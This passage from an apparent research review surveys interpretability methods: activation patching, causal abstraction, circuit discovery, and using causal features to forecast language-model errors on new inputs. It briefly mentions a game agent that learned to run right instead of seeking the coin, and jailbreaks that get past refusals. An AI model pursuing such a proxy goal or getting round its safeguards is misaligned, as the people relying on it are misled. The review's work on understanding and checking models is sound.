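On a training level where *u* is 2, for example, the coin agent's score for "right" is 2. Setting *v* to 1 changes the score to 2 − 3 = −1, which reveals the silent term even though the level has no coin behind the character. Overwriting the idle copy *w* changes nothing, which shows that the score doesn't depend on *w*, something no set of levels could show. The analyst still has to think of testing *v* and choose a value that the network might really produce, because behavior under impossible activations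 may be irrelevant to deployment.

Activation patching replaces a feature's value with one taken from another input. The analyst runs the network on a source input, records the feature's value, and then substitutes that value while running the network on a base input. Each value is one the network produces on some input, but no input may produce the patched and unpatched values together.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the procedure with a tiny network for the logical "and". Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 0 or 1, and its two neurons compute

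*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A natural hypothesis is that *h*₁ stores the first input and *h*₂ the second. We can test this by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and patching *h*₁. If the hypothesis is right, the patched network has a 1 stored for each input and should answer "true". But *h*₁ becomes 0.60 and *h*₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false".

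### Matching a network to a simpler algorithm

The hypothesis in this example is a small causal model with a variable for each input and a rule that combines them. Such a model is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables and on the matching parts of the network always have corresponding effects. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers measure how often they do. For one variable and *n* possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

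IIA = (1/*n*²) Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's answer on *b* after a patch from *s*, *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's answer after the same exchange, and 1[…] equals 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the patch does nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs, as *Causal Abstraction* notes.

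For patches on *h*₁ in the "and" network, 15 of the 16 pairs agree, an accuracy of 94%. The hypothesis is nearly right, but *x*₁ is spread across both neurons rather than held in *h*₁ alone. The two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating back gives one direction that equals *x*₁ and one that equals *x*₂. Patching along those directions gives agreement on all 16 pairs.

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such rotations by training. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation so that the patched network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. They tested it on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. In the first layer, the search found subspaces that matched the variables "first pair equal" and "second pair equal"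 with up to 100% accuracy. No match with whole neurons exceeded 73%. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 50%.

A feature can score perfectly and still represent something other than what it seems to. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". One subspace behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. A further search split this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the network had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same search failed to split the feature in the equality network (51%), which suggests that this network does represent equality itself.

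Rotations are a restricted family of maps between network and algorithm, and the restriction is essential. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can produce every output. A complicated map can then serve as a lookup table that supplies, for each patch, activations that produce the algorithm's answer.

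Flexible maps did much the same in practice, even for networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, a sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched a simple algorithm for this task to models with random weights with 100% accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training. This favors linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

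A flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training sentences. If we treat the two sets of names as environments, the match was excellent in the first but did not carry over to the second. This counts only against that particular map, because a simpler map to the same algorithm might have worked for both sets of names. But the failure shows why accuracy on the kind of input used to find a map is weak evidence about a mechanism, and why it helps to test in a second environment.

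### What the evidence can identify

Joshi and colleagues describe these problems in terms of identifiability. Evidence identifies a quantity if it rules out all but one value, or all but a group of equivalent ones. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetized. We can't tell which by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, what we can learn about a feature depends on which inputs and interventions are available.

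Patching a two-dimensional subspace gives the same result whichever pair of axes we use to describe it. The experiment may identify the subspace, but it gives no reason to call one axis "honesty" and the other "formality". Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features, have a similar ambiguity. Suppose an encoder *r* turns activations into features and a decoder *q* turns them back. For any reversible mixing *m* of the features, an encoder that applies *r* and then *m*, paired with a decoder that undoes *m* and then applies *q*, reconstructs the activations equally well. Rewarding sparse features rules out many mixings but doesn't guarantee a unique set of features.

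Sparse shift autoencoders, which Joshi worked on earlier, learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, though not their order or scale. The success of invariant prediction also depended on how much the environments differed. Showing that the model uses the recovered features still requires an intervention.

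Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate them with a model's refusals of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses that information |
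| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether other mechanisms exist; whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

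They argue that patching alone can only support claims about interventions, because a counterfactual claim also needs a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for questions about particular activations. The weights fully specify how the network computes, so an analyst can rerun the same prompt with the activations changed and see whether the model refuses. The objection does apply to questions about a concept. To ask what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful, an analyst must decide which other activations should change along with that representation.

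No level in the table guarantees that a finding will hold on new inputs. Transportability is the property of a causal effect that remains valid in a new setting, or that we can recalculate for it. Suppose that strengthening some feature makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests in plain words and 30% of those in a role-play. If 80% of the test prompts are plain, the overall refusal rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

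If only 20% of the requests in deployment are plain, the rate falls to 42%. The effect on each kind of request hasn't changed, so a developer who knows the new mix can predict the new rate. This calculation doesn't work for requests in an untested format, such as computer code, because nobody has measured the effect on them.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level that each method can establish with the level that the wording suggests. Of the 185 claims with a score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the evidence supports, with a 95% interval of 44% to 63%. Typically, researchers referred to "the circuit" after a patching experiment, or wrote that a model "encodes" something on the basis of a probe.

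Language models assigned the levels with some human oversight, and agreement among seven of the models was moderate. Many researchers also use "encodes" loosely to mean that a probe can read the information. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that depended only on such conventions, the figure fell to 47%. The study is about wording, so it doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong. To predict a model's behavior, it still helps to check which experiment supports a word like "encodes".

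### Is success on practical tasks enough?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this machinery. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and others, who recommend judging methods by how well they do on practical tasks that stand in for the ultimate goal. If a feature lets a developer detect or prevent bad behavior on well-chosen tasks, it is useful even if no one has proved that it is the model's unique representation of a concept. Testing on tasks also guards against a known problem with measures such as sparsity or reconstruction error, which can look good when a method reveals little about the model.

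Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. They cite the example of probes based on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the data changed. Similarly, a high score on CoinRun's training levels can't rule out that the agent has only learned to move right.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A pragmatist can reply that the coin levels were badly chosen and add levels with the coin elsewhere, which is a practical way to rule out the rival explanation without a theorem. But knowing which levels to add requires some idea of the rival explanations, which identifiability theory is meant to supply. It is unclear how much the theory helps with this in practice. Joshi and colleagues say that testing whether their framework can predict failures remains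 future work.

### An acceptance rule for circuits

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) combines invariance and intervention in a rule for deciding whether to accept a circuit found by another method. A circuit that explains a behavior on one set of prompts may not explain it on another, so the rule, called triangulation, tests the circuit across environments. These are languages, scripts or styles that can express the same meaning.

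Long's main example is translation into French, where the model must choose between masculine, feminine and gender-inclusive forms. A score *M* measures how strongly the model favors the inclusive form at the first point where the French text has to mark gender. Switching the source text between English, German and Spanish counts as a change of environment, but changing "he" to "she" does not, because it changes the meaning.

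A circuit has to meet three requirements:

- Necessity: disabling the circuit lowers *M* by at least a set amount.
- Sufficiency: patching the circuit with activations from a text that requires a different gender form moves *M* in the predicted direction by at least a set amount. The patched activations must also stay close to the original ones.
- Invariance: patching the circuit with activations from a text with the same meaning in another language barely changes *M*. Patching features that only identify the language also barely changes it.

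The analyst draws many such interventions at random. The triangulation score is the share that produce the predicted result. Long accepts the circuit only if the score reaches a threshold both overall and in each language.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the analyst runs 20 interventions in each of three languages, with 20, 20 and 12 successes. The overall score is 52/60, or 0.87, which would pass, but the third language scores only 12/20, or 0.6, so the rule rejects the circuit. With a uniform prior, Long's formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.78 for the third language. The whole interval is below the threshold, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Even for a language with 20 successes out of 20, the interval starts at about 0.84, only slightly above the threshold.

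Triangulation goes beyond invariant causal prediction by testing interventions. *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, an abstract of the proposal, sets two requirements. First, the distribution of the score, given the circuit's internal states, must be the same in every environment. Second, the effects of interventions must be large enough and keep the same direction across environments. The first requirement is the criterion from invariant causal prediction, with a circuit as the set of predictors, and a whole layer would satisfy it automatically. The second excludes an idle copy of a feature, because changing the copy has no effect. The longer paper has three requirements, all of which concern interventions.

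A whole layer might also meet those three requirements, provided the model treats the languages alike. Disabling a layer ruins the translation, and patching all of it transfers the gender form from the source text. Language features can't affect the output through a layer that the analyst holds fixed. The limit on how far patched activations may move could exclude some layers, but the three requirements don't favor small circuits. Long's procedure keeps circuits small during the search for candidates, by removing connections as long as the score stays within 10% of the original.

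The rule also allows the same mechanism to have a different circuit in each language, with a learned map that translates activations from one language to another before patching. This is reasonable because a model may carry out the same step with partly different components in different languages. But the result of Sutter and colleagues applies to these maps too, since a flexible enough map could make unrelated circuits appear to match. Long's protocol reduces this risk by fitting the maps on data that isn't used in the final test. Testing on unfamiliar names or topics would reduce it further.

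Long acknowledges that passing the test doesn't show that a circuit is the only one responsible, because several redundant circuits could all pass. The outcome also depends on whether the texts have the same meaning, and a language model that checks this may miss the same differences as the model under study. The paper specifies models, datasets and rival methods for an experiment and describes the expected results, but it reports no actual results. It therefore doesn't show how many circuits that pass ordinary patching tests would fail this one.

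## Do circuits found on one kind of input hold on another?

Triangulation, Long's acceptance rule, starts from a circuit found by another method. Researchers found the first circuits by hand. One of the best known, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. It explains how the model continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit consists of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

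Automatic circuit discovery treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (which process each position separately), and an edge runs from one component to a later one that uses its output. ACDC, a method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests the edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the task. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge and keep the edges with the largest effects.

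An analyst can compare two circuits by structure or by function. The usual measure of structural overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. To compare function, the analyst tests whether a circuit found on one kind of input still works on the other.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. On common words, the effect of removing A is just below ACDC's threshold, so ACDC deletes A and then has to keep B. On rare words, the effect is just above the threshold, so ACDC keeps A and can delete B. If the two circuits share three other edges, their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, yet each circuit works on both kinds of words.

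### Good averages and bad failures

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how closely it matches the full model on average. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) noted that few studies had tested circuits on prompts in a different format from those used to find them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for worst cases and showed that some circuits fail even when the format stays the same.

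Researchers ran the indirect-object circuit on a million pairs of sentences. The circuit processed the first sentence of each pair, while the rest of the model received activations from the second. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, which is zero if both give every possible next word the same probability. The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. The first sentence in the worst case was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model gave "Tiffany" a probability close to 1, while the circuit gave "them" the highest probability.

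This test was harsher than the original one, in which both sentences mentioned the same place and object. With the original pairing, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average, which a researcher looking only at the average would have missed.

Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But gender may matter as much as romance. In all ten of the worst cases from the harsher test, someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, and the second sentence contains only male names. Four of the ten gifts are basketballs, which aren't obviously romantic.

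A circuit for completing Python documentation also failed badly on some inputs. A third circuit did much better. It completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

A circuit can also match a model well on average while missing some of the model's relevant parts. *Interpretability in the Wild* compared its circuit with a simpler one that left out some heads, including the backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. Both circuits matched the full model about equally well on average. But when the researchers disabled the same heads in the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model performed much better.

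### Word frequency as a set of environments

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a change in a circuit's structure shows that the model computes something differently. Their main task was pure copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target word next. In the corrupted prompts, other random words replace the repeated five.

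In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single band, defined by how often a word occurs in the models' training text. A fifth condition drew on all four bands in natural proportions. These conditions are environments in which the words change but the copying rule does not. The researchers matched the bands for word length so that length would not explain any difference. They ran ACDC on five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Using three sets of prompts per condition for each model gave 75 circuits.

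The circuits looked specialized in their structure. In every model except the smallest, the circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. This difference was statistically reliable in all five models but small compared with the variation between repeated runs. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two circuits from different bands.

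In the functional tests, however, the edges that distinguished one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that distinguished one band's circuit raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, called transfer efficiency, was 97%. It would have been near zero if those edges had helped only on their own band. Adding an equal number of random edges raised accuracy by about one point.

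| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Small models trained on two rules | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

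The last row reports a positive control, which checks that the method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules, and disabling components confirmed that six of them used different parts of the network for each rule. In these six, circuits for different rules overlapped little, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

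The edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal edges and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model often failed at the task, so its figures are less reliable. Keeping only the edges found in every condition can omit an important edge when the same information can take another route, just as invariant causal prediction can omit an important variable when a substitute exists. Keeping the edges found in most conditions handles such substitutes much better, but it lacks the guarantee of invariant causal prediction.

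Activation patching supports the same conclusion without relying on ACDC. When activations from a second prompt were patched in at the end of the first, the four larger models gave the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

### How strong is the evidence for one mechanism?

These results rule out a large difference between bands but not a small one. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The distinguishing edges did help their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to how they disabled edges, because the advantage nearly disappeared when they used zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts. But zeros made the three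 largest models almost unable to copy, which left little to measure. With average activations, the advantage was about 7 points in two of the models but not statistically significant.

Circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found on rare words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rare ones. This is probably because the rare-word circuits are larger and include most of the edges in the common-word circuits. So even if the model uses a single mechanism, a circuit found on easy inputs can be too incomplete to explain the model's behavior on harder ones.

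The one clear effect of frequency on the computation was that the models settled on their final answer in later layers when the words were rare. The study did not test whether the frequency bands use the same edge at different positions in the text, or use different features within the same component.

A smaller replication used grammar instead of copying. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and only one of the five models showed a reliable advantage, of 1.9 points, when a circuit was tested on its own band. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, so that pattern seems specific to copying.

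### Scores that include rejected connections

Many studies score a circuit by keeping every output of its components, including connections that the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with a stricter score that keeps only the selected edges. For the edges common to all five conditions, the lenient score was 22 percentage points higher than the strict one in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest (about 97% versus about 12%).

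Most of the largest model's performance on this task depends on connections missing from the diagram, but an analyst using the lenient score would conclude that the universal edges explain almost all of it. In an invariance test, a lenient score can be high in every environment even if the circuit explains little in any of them.

### The same heads with different signals

A mechanism can also change while its list of components stays the same. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. Their method, ACC++, identifies the earlier word each attention head focuses on. It splits the head's input into small signals from earlier components and removes the most influential ones until the head no longer focuses on that word. The removed signals become the circuit's edges, and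 the method then traces the heads that produced them in the same way.

The prompts varied in wording and in whether the recipient's name came first or second. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families by name order, and wording made little difference. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two orders. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the circuits formed many smaller families by wording. Different environments can therefore be needed to reveal how circuits vary in different models.

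In GPT-2 small, one head that copies the answer to the output belonged to both families but received different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. That signal can't identify the recipient when the recipient comes first, and in those prompts the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. A diagram that showed only which heads were involved would not have shown this difference.

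The same team found a similar pattern in a multilingual model across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages also tended to have more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so we don't know how much the difference matters for behavior. A language model wrote their descriptions of the signals, and they call these descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, a mechanism that detects the second item in a pair might work poorly on a list of three names, and that would be easy to test.

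### How much of a circuit is chance?

Even with a fixed task and fixed inputs, many circuits may reproduce a network's behavior equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to examine exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

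They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches by interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. XOR has only four input combinations and the tests covered them all, so no new environment made of ordinary inputs could have ruled out any of these explanations.

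When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced that number. These are toy networks, and language models have to handle far more varied tasks, which might also reduce the number of possible interpretations. But greater size alone is unlikely to do so.

Exhaustive search is also possible for a few parts of a real model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports interventions on all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but three heads together reached the target of 0.9. Studying heads one at a time would have greatly understated their combined effect.

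In larger models, researchers can repeat circuit discovery and see how much the resulting circuit changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using gradient-based methods on three language models and three standard tasks. The table gives the average overlap between circuits and how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

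| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did, probably because resampling left fewer distinct prompts. It draws prompts with replacement, so each new dataset repeats some prompts and omits more than a third of the originals. The model's weights were identical throughout, so the lower overlap between circuits does not reflect a change in the model.

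Part of the instability comes from the inputs. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Gradient estimates of the effect varied more, often by more than their average size.

The settings of the discovery method can matter even more. On the year-completion task, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for one model. Their errors were almost the same, 20% and 19%, but they shared only three edges. This variance analysis is less informative on the indirect-object task, where every circuit for that model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts. Low overlap between those circuits mostly shows that poor explanations differ from each other.

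To tell whether a circuit changes between environments, an analyst therefore needs to know how much it changes within one. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times per condition, keeping the edges found in most of those extractions, and testing each resulting circuit on the other conditions. All of these steps can still rely on averages, so the worst cases need a separate check.

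### Does a stable circuit predict good generalization?

A model that solves every version of a task in the same way might be more likely to handle new versions. Sun (2025) tested this idea in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Sun scored every edge by how much performance drops without it, ranked the edges by score, and measured the correlation between the rankings for different subtasks, where 1 means the rankings are identical. This method doesn't require deciding which edges belong to a circuit.

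The first experiment tested addition in gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. At a correlation cutoff of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five families, such as those where the first number was longer and those where the second was. The model used different circuits for pairs such as 1234 + 56 and 56 + 1234, which a model that understood addition would treat alike. It was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

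In the second experiment, phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, evaluated logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not", "True" and "False", adding parentheses never changes the answer. Yet for these expressions, the circuits differed significantly with and without parentheses, and adding parentheses lowered accuracy by 40%. The circuits also differed when the expressions contained "and" or "or", but accuracy stayed fairly steady. Sun considers this change appropriate because parentheses can change the order of evaluation, and therefore the answer, in such expressions.

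So the circuits changed in all three kinds of expression, but accuracy dropped sharply in only one. An analyst could not have identified which one from stability alone, and would also have needed to know when the correct procedure changes. That is easy to know for logic but much harder for a task such as giving good advice.

In a third experiment, two larger models judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step increased both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. But Sun had split the questions into groups at random, so the experiment measured how consistent the circuits were across similar samples, not across different kinds of question.

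Sun acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same procedure, as the copying experiments later showed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Mariya Toneva, addresses this by estimating whether models share an interpretation from how similar their representations are, without specifying the interpretation.

The evidence that stability predicts generalization is suggestive but limited. Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks and did not run the circuit from one subtask on another. Forecasting would mean using the circuits to predict which inputs a model will fail on before measuring its accuracy on them.

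## Do causal internal features predict behavior on new inputs?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) makes the kind of forecast that Sun's study lacked, mainly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter Meta model. It tests whether features that cause the model's answers on familiar inputs predict its mistakes on unfamiliar ones better than features that only correlate with correct answers.

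### Two ways to forecast a mistake

One of their tasks is a version of the indirect-object task. The prompt "Mary and John were working at the school. Mary decided to give a book to" should be completed with "John". Earlier research suggested that models solve this task with a position variable, which records whether the name that appears only once came first or second. Its value here is "second", because "John" comes after "Mary".

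The first forecasting method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Use distributed alignment search on those prompts to find a subspace that carries the position variable. For this task, the subspace had 256 dimensions and lay in layers 9 to 12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name.
3. Run the model on a new prompt. Suppose it has the names of the poets Li Bai and Du Fu in Chinese characters, Du Fu gives the book, and the model answers "Li Bai", the first name.
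4. Copy the subspace's value from this run into runs on the familiar prompts. In the prompt about Mary and John, the answer should change from "John" to "Mary", the first name there.

The score is the share of the *k* familiar prompts that give the expected answer after the patch:

score = (1/*k*) Σ 1[patched answer to prompt *i* = expected answer to prompt *i*].

If 15 of 16 familiar prompts give the expected answer, the score is 0.94, and the model probably found "Li Bai" by its usual procedure. If only 9 do, the score is 0.56. In that case the subspace held no clear position, so the model probably reached the answer another way, which makes the answer less trustworthy.

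The forecast goes wrong if the model clearly stores the wrong position, because its wrong answer and the patched answers will then agree. Under the paper's method, the analyst can also take the expected position from the prompt instead of the model's answer. That would catch such mistakes, but an analyst who can do this already knows the right answer and doesn't need a forecast.

The second method, value probing, uses the same subspace without patching. A linear classifier learns to predict the position from the subspace, using the correctly answered prompts as training data. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely position, perhaps 0.98 if the value is clear and 0.55 if it isn't. Value probing takes much less compute than patching because it needs no extra runs of the model. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when mistakes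 are rare.

Value probing can give a high score to activations unlike any in its training data, because a linear classifier's confidence increases with distance from its boundary.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues changed the prompts of each task in two ways.

- **Names.** The model names the person who receives the object. The new prompts used Chinese names or rephrased the sentence as a story with a question.
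- **Prices.** The model decides whether a price lies between two bounds. The new prompts used a different currency sign or contained typos.
- **Cities.** The model names the country of a city. The new prompts had a Japanese template or began with two example cities from one country, such as Suriname.
- **Exam questions.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The new prompts relabeled the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added a fifth option claiming that the correct answer was A.
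- **Harry Potter.** The model has instructions to pretend that it doesn't know the Harry Potter books, and a user asks which book a passage comes from. The new prompts contained longer passages or a rephrased request.

All ten changes made the model less accurate, by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

The researchers compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. One was confidence, the probability that the model gave to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using activations from the last token of the prompt or from outside the causal subspace. They also trained such a probe on the causal variable itself.

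They measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table covers seven of the ten shifts. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, it shows the AUROC of whichever version did best on each shift.

| Shift | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
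|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices: new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: new examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: false option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
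| Harry Potter: rephrased request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. Value probing was much less consistent.

An analyst comparing the methods on familiar inputs could easily have chosen the wrong one. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on prices, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 with a new currency sign. On the names task, rephrasing the sentence lowered the same kind of probe's score from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

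The pattern appears across a range of shifts in the cities task. When the example cities were from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and one measure of its confidence predicted its mistakes as well as counterfactual simulation did (scores of 0.933 and 0.932). When the examples were from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the confidence measure's score fell to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation was almost unchanged at 0.931.

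A probe trained for accuracy on the causal variable itself still dropped from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency sign changed, so finding the right location was not enough. The results of counterfactual simulation also depended on how the patched answers were scored. It reached 0.856 on that shift by extracting the yes or no from the model's reply, but a simpler version that compared the first tokens of the replies scored only 0.624. For exam questions and Harry Potter, the causal variable was at the last token of the prompt, so the two probes in the table are nearly the same there. Those tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether causal locations are better than others.

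### How far the result reaches

Huang and colleagues deliberately changed only conditions that were irrelevant to the task. For example, the right way to compare prices is the same in dollars and pounds, so a model that compares them properly should still succeed when the currency changes. Deployment can also bring situations that require a different procedure, but none of the ten shifts required one.

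The forecasts also concerned whether the model would be correct, not what it was trying to do. For the coin agent that always runs to the right, the causal feature found on the training levels would track the right end of the level. If this feature were copied from a level with the coin elsewhere into the training levels, the agent would still run to the right, so the score would be high and the method would forecast success. That forecast would be wrong, even though the same evidence would correctly predict that the agent runs to the right.

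The method also needs a causal model of the task in advance. Researchers had already worked one out for names and prices. The subjects in MMLU, such as abstract algebra and international law, have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so Huang and colleagues could use only a variable for the position of the chosen option. Confidence scored 0.810 on familiar exam questions, slightly ahead of value probing (0.798) and counterfactual simulation (0.785). The partial causal model was still useful when they added the false option. But no one has even a partial causal model for most of what people ask of a language model.

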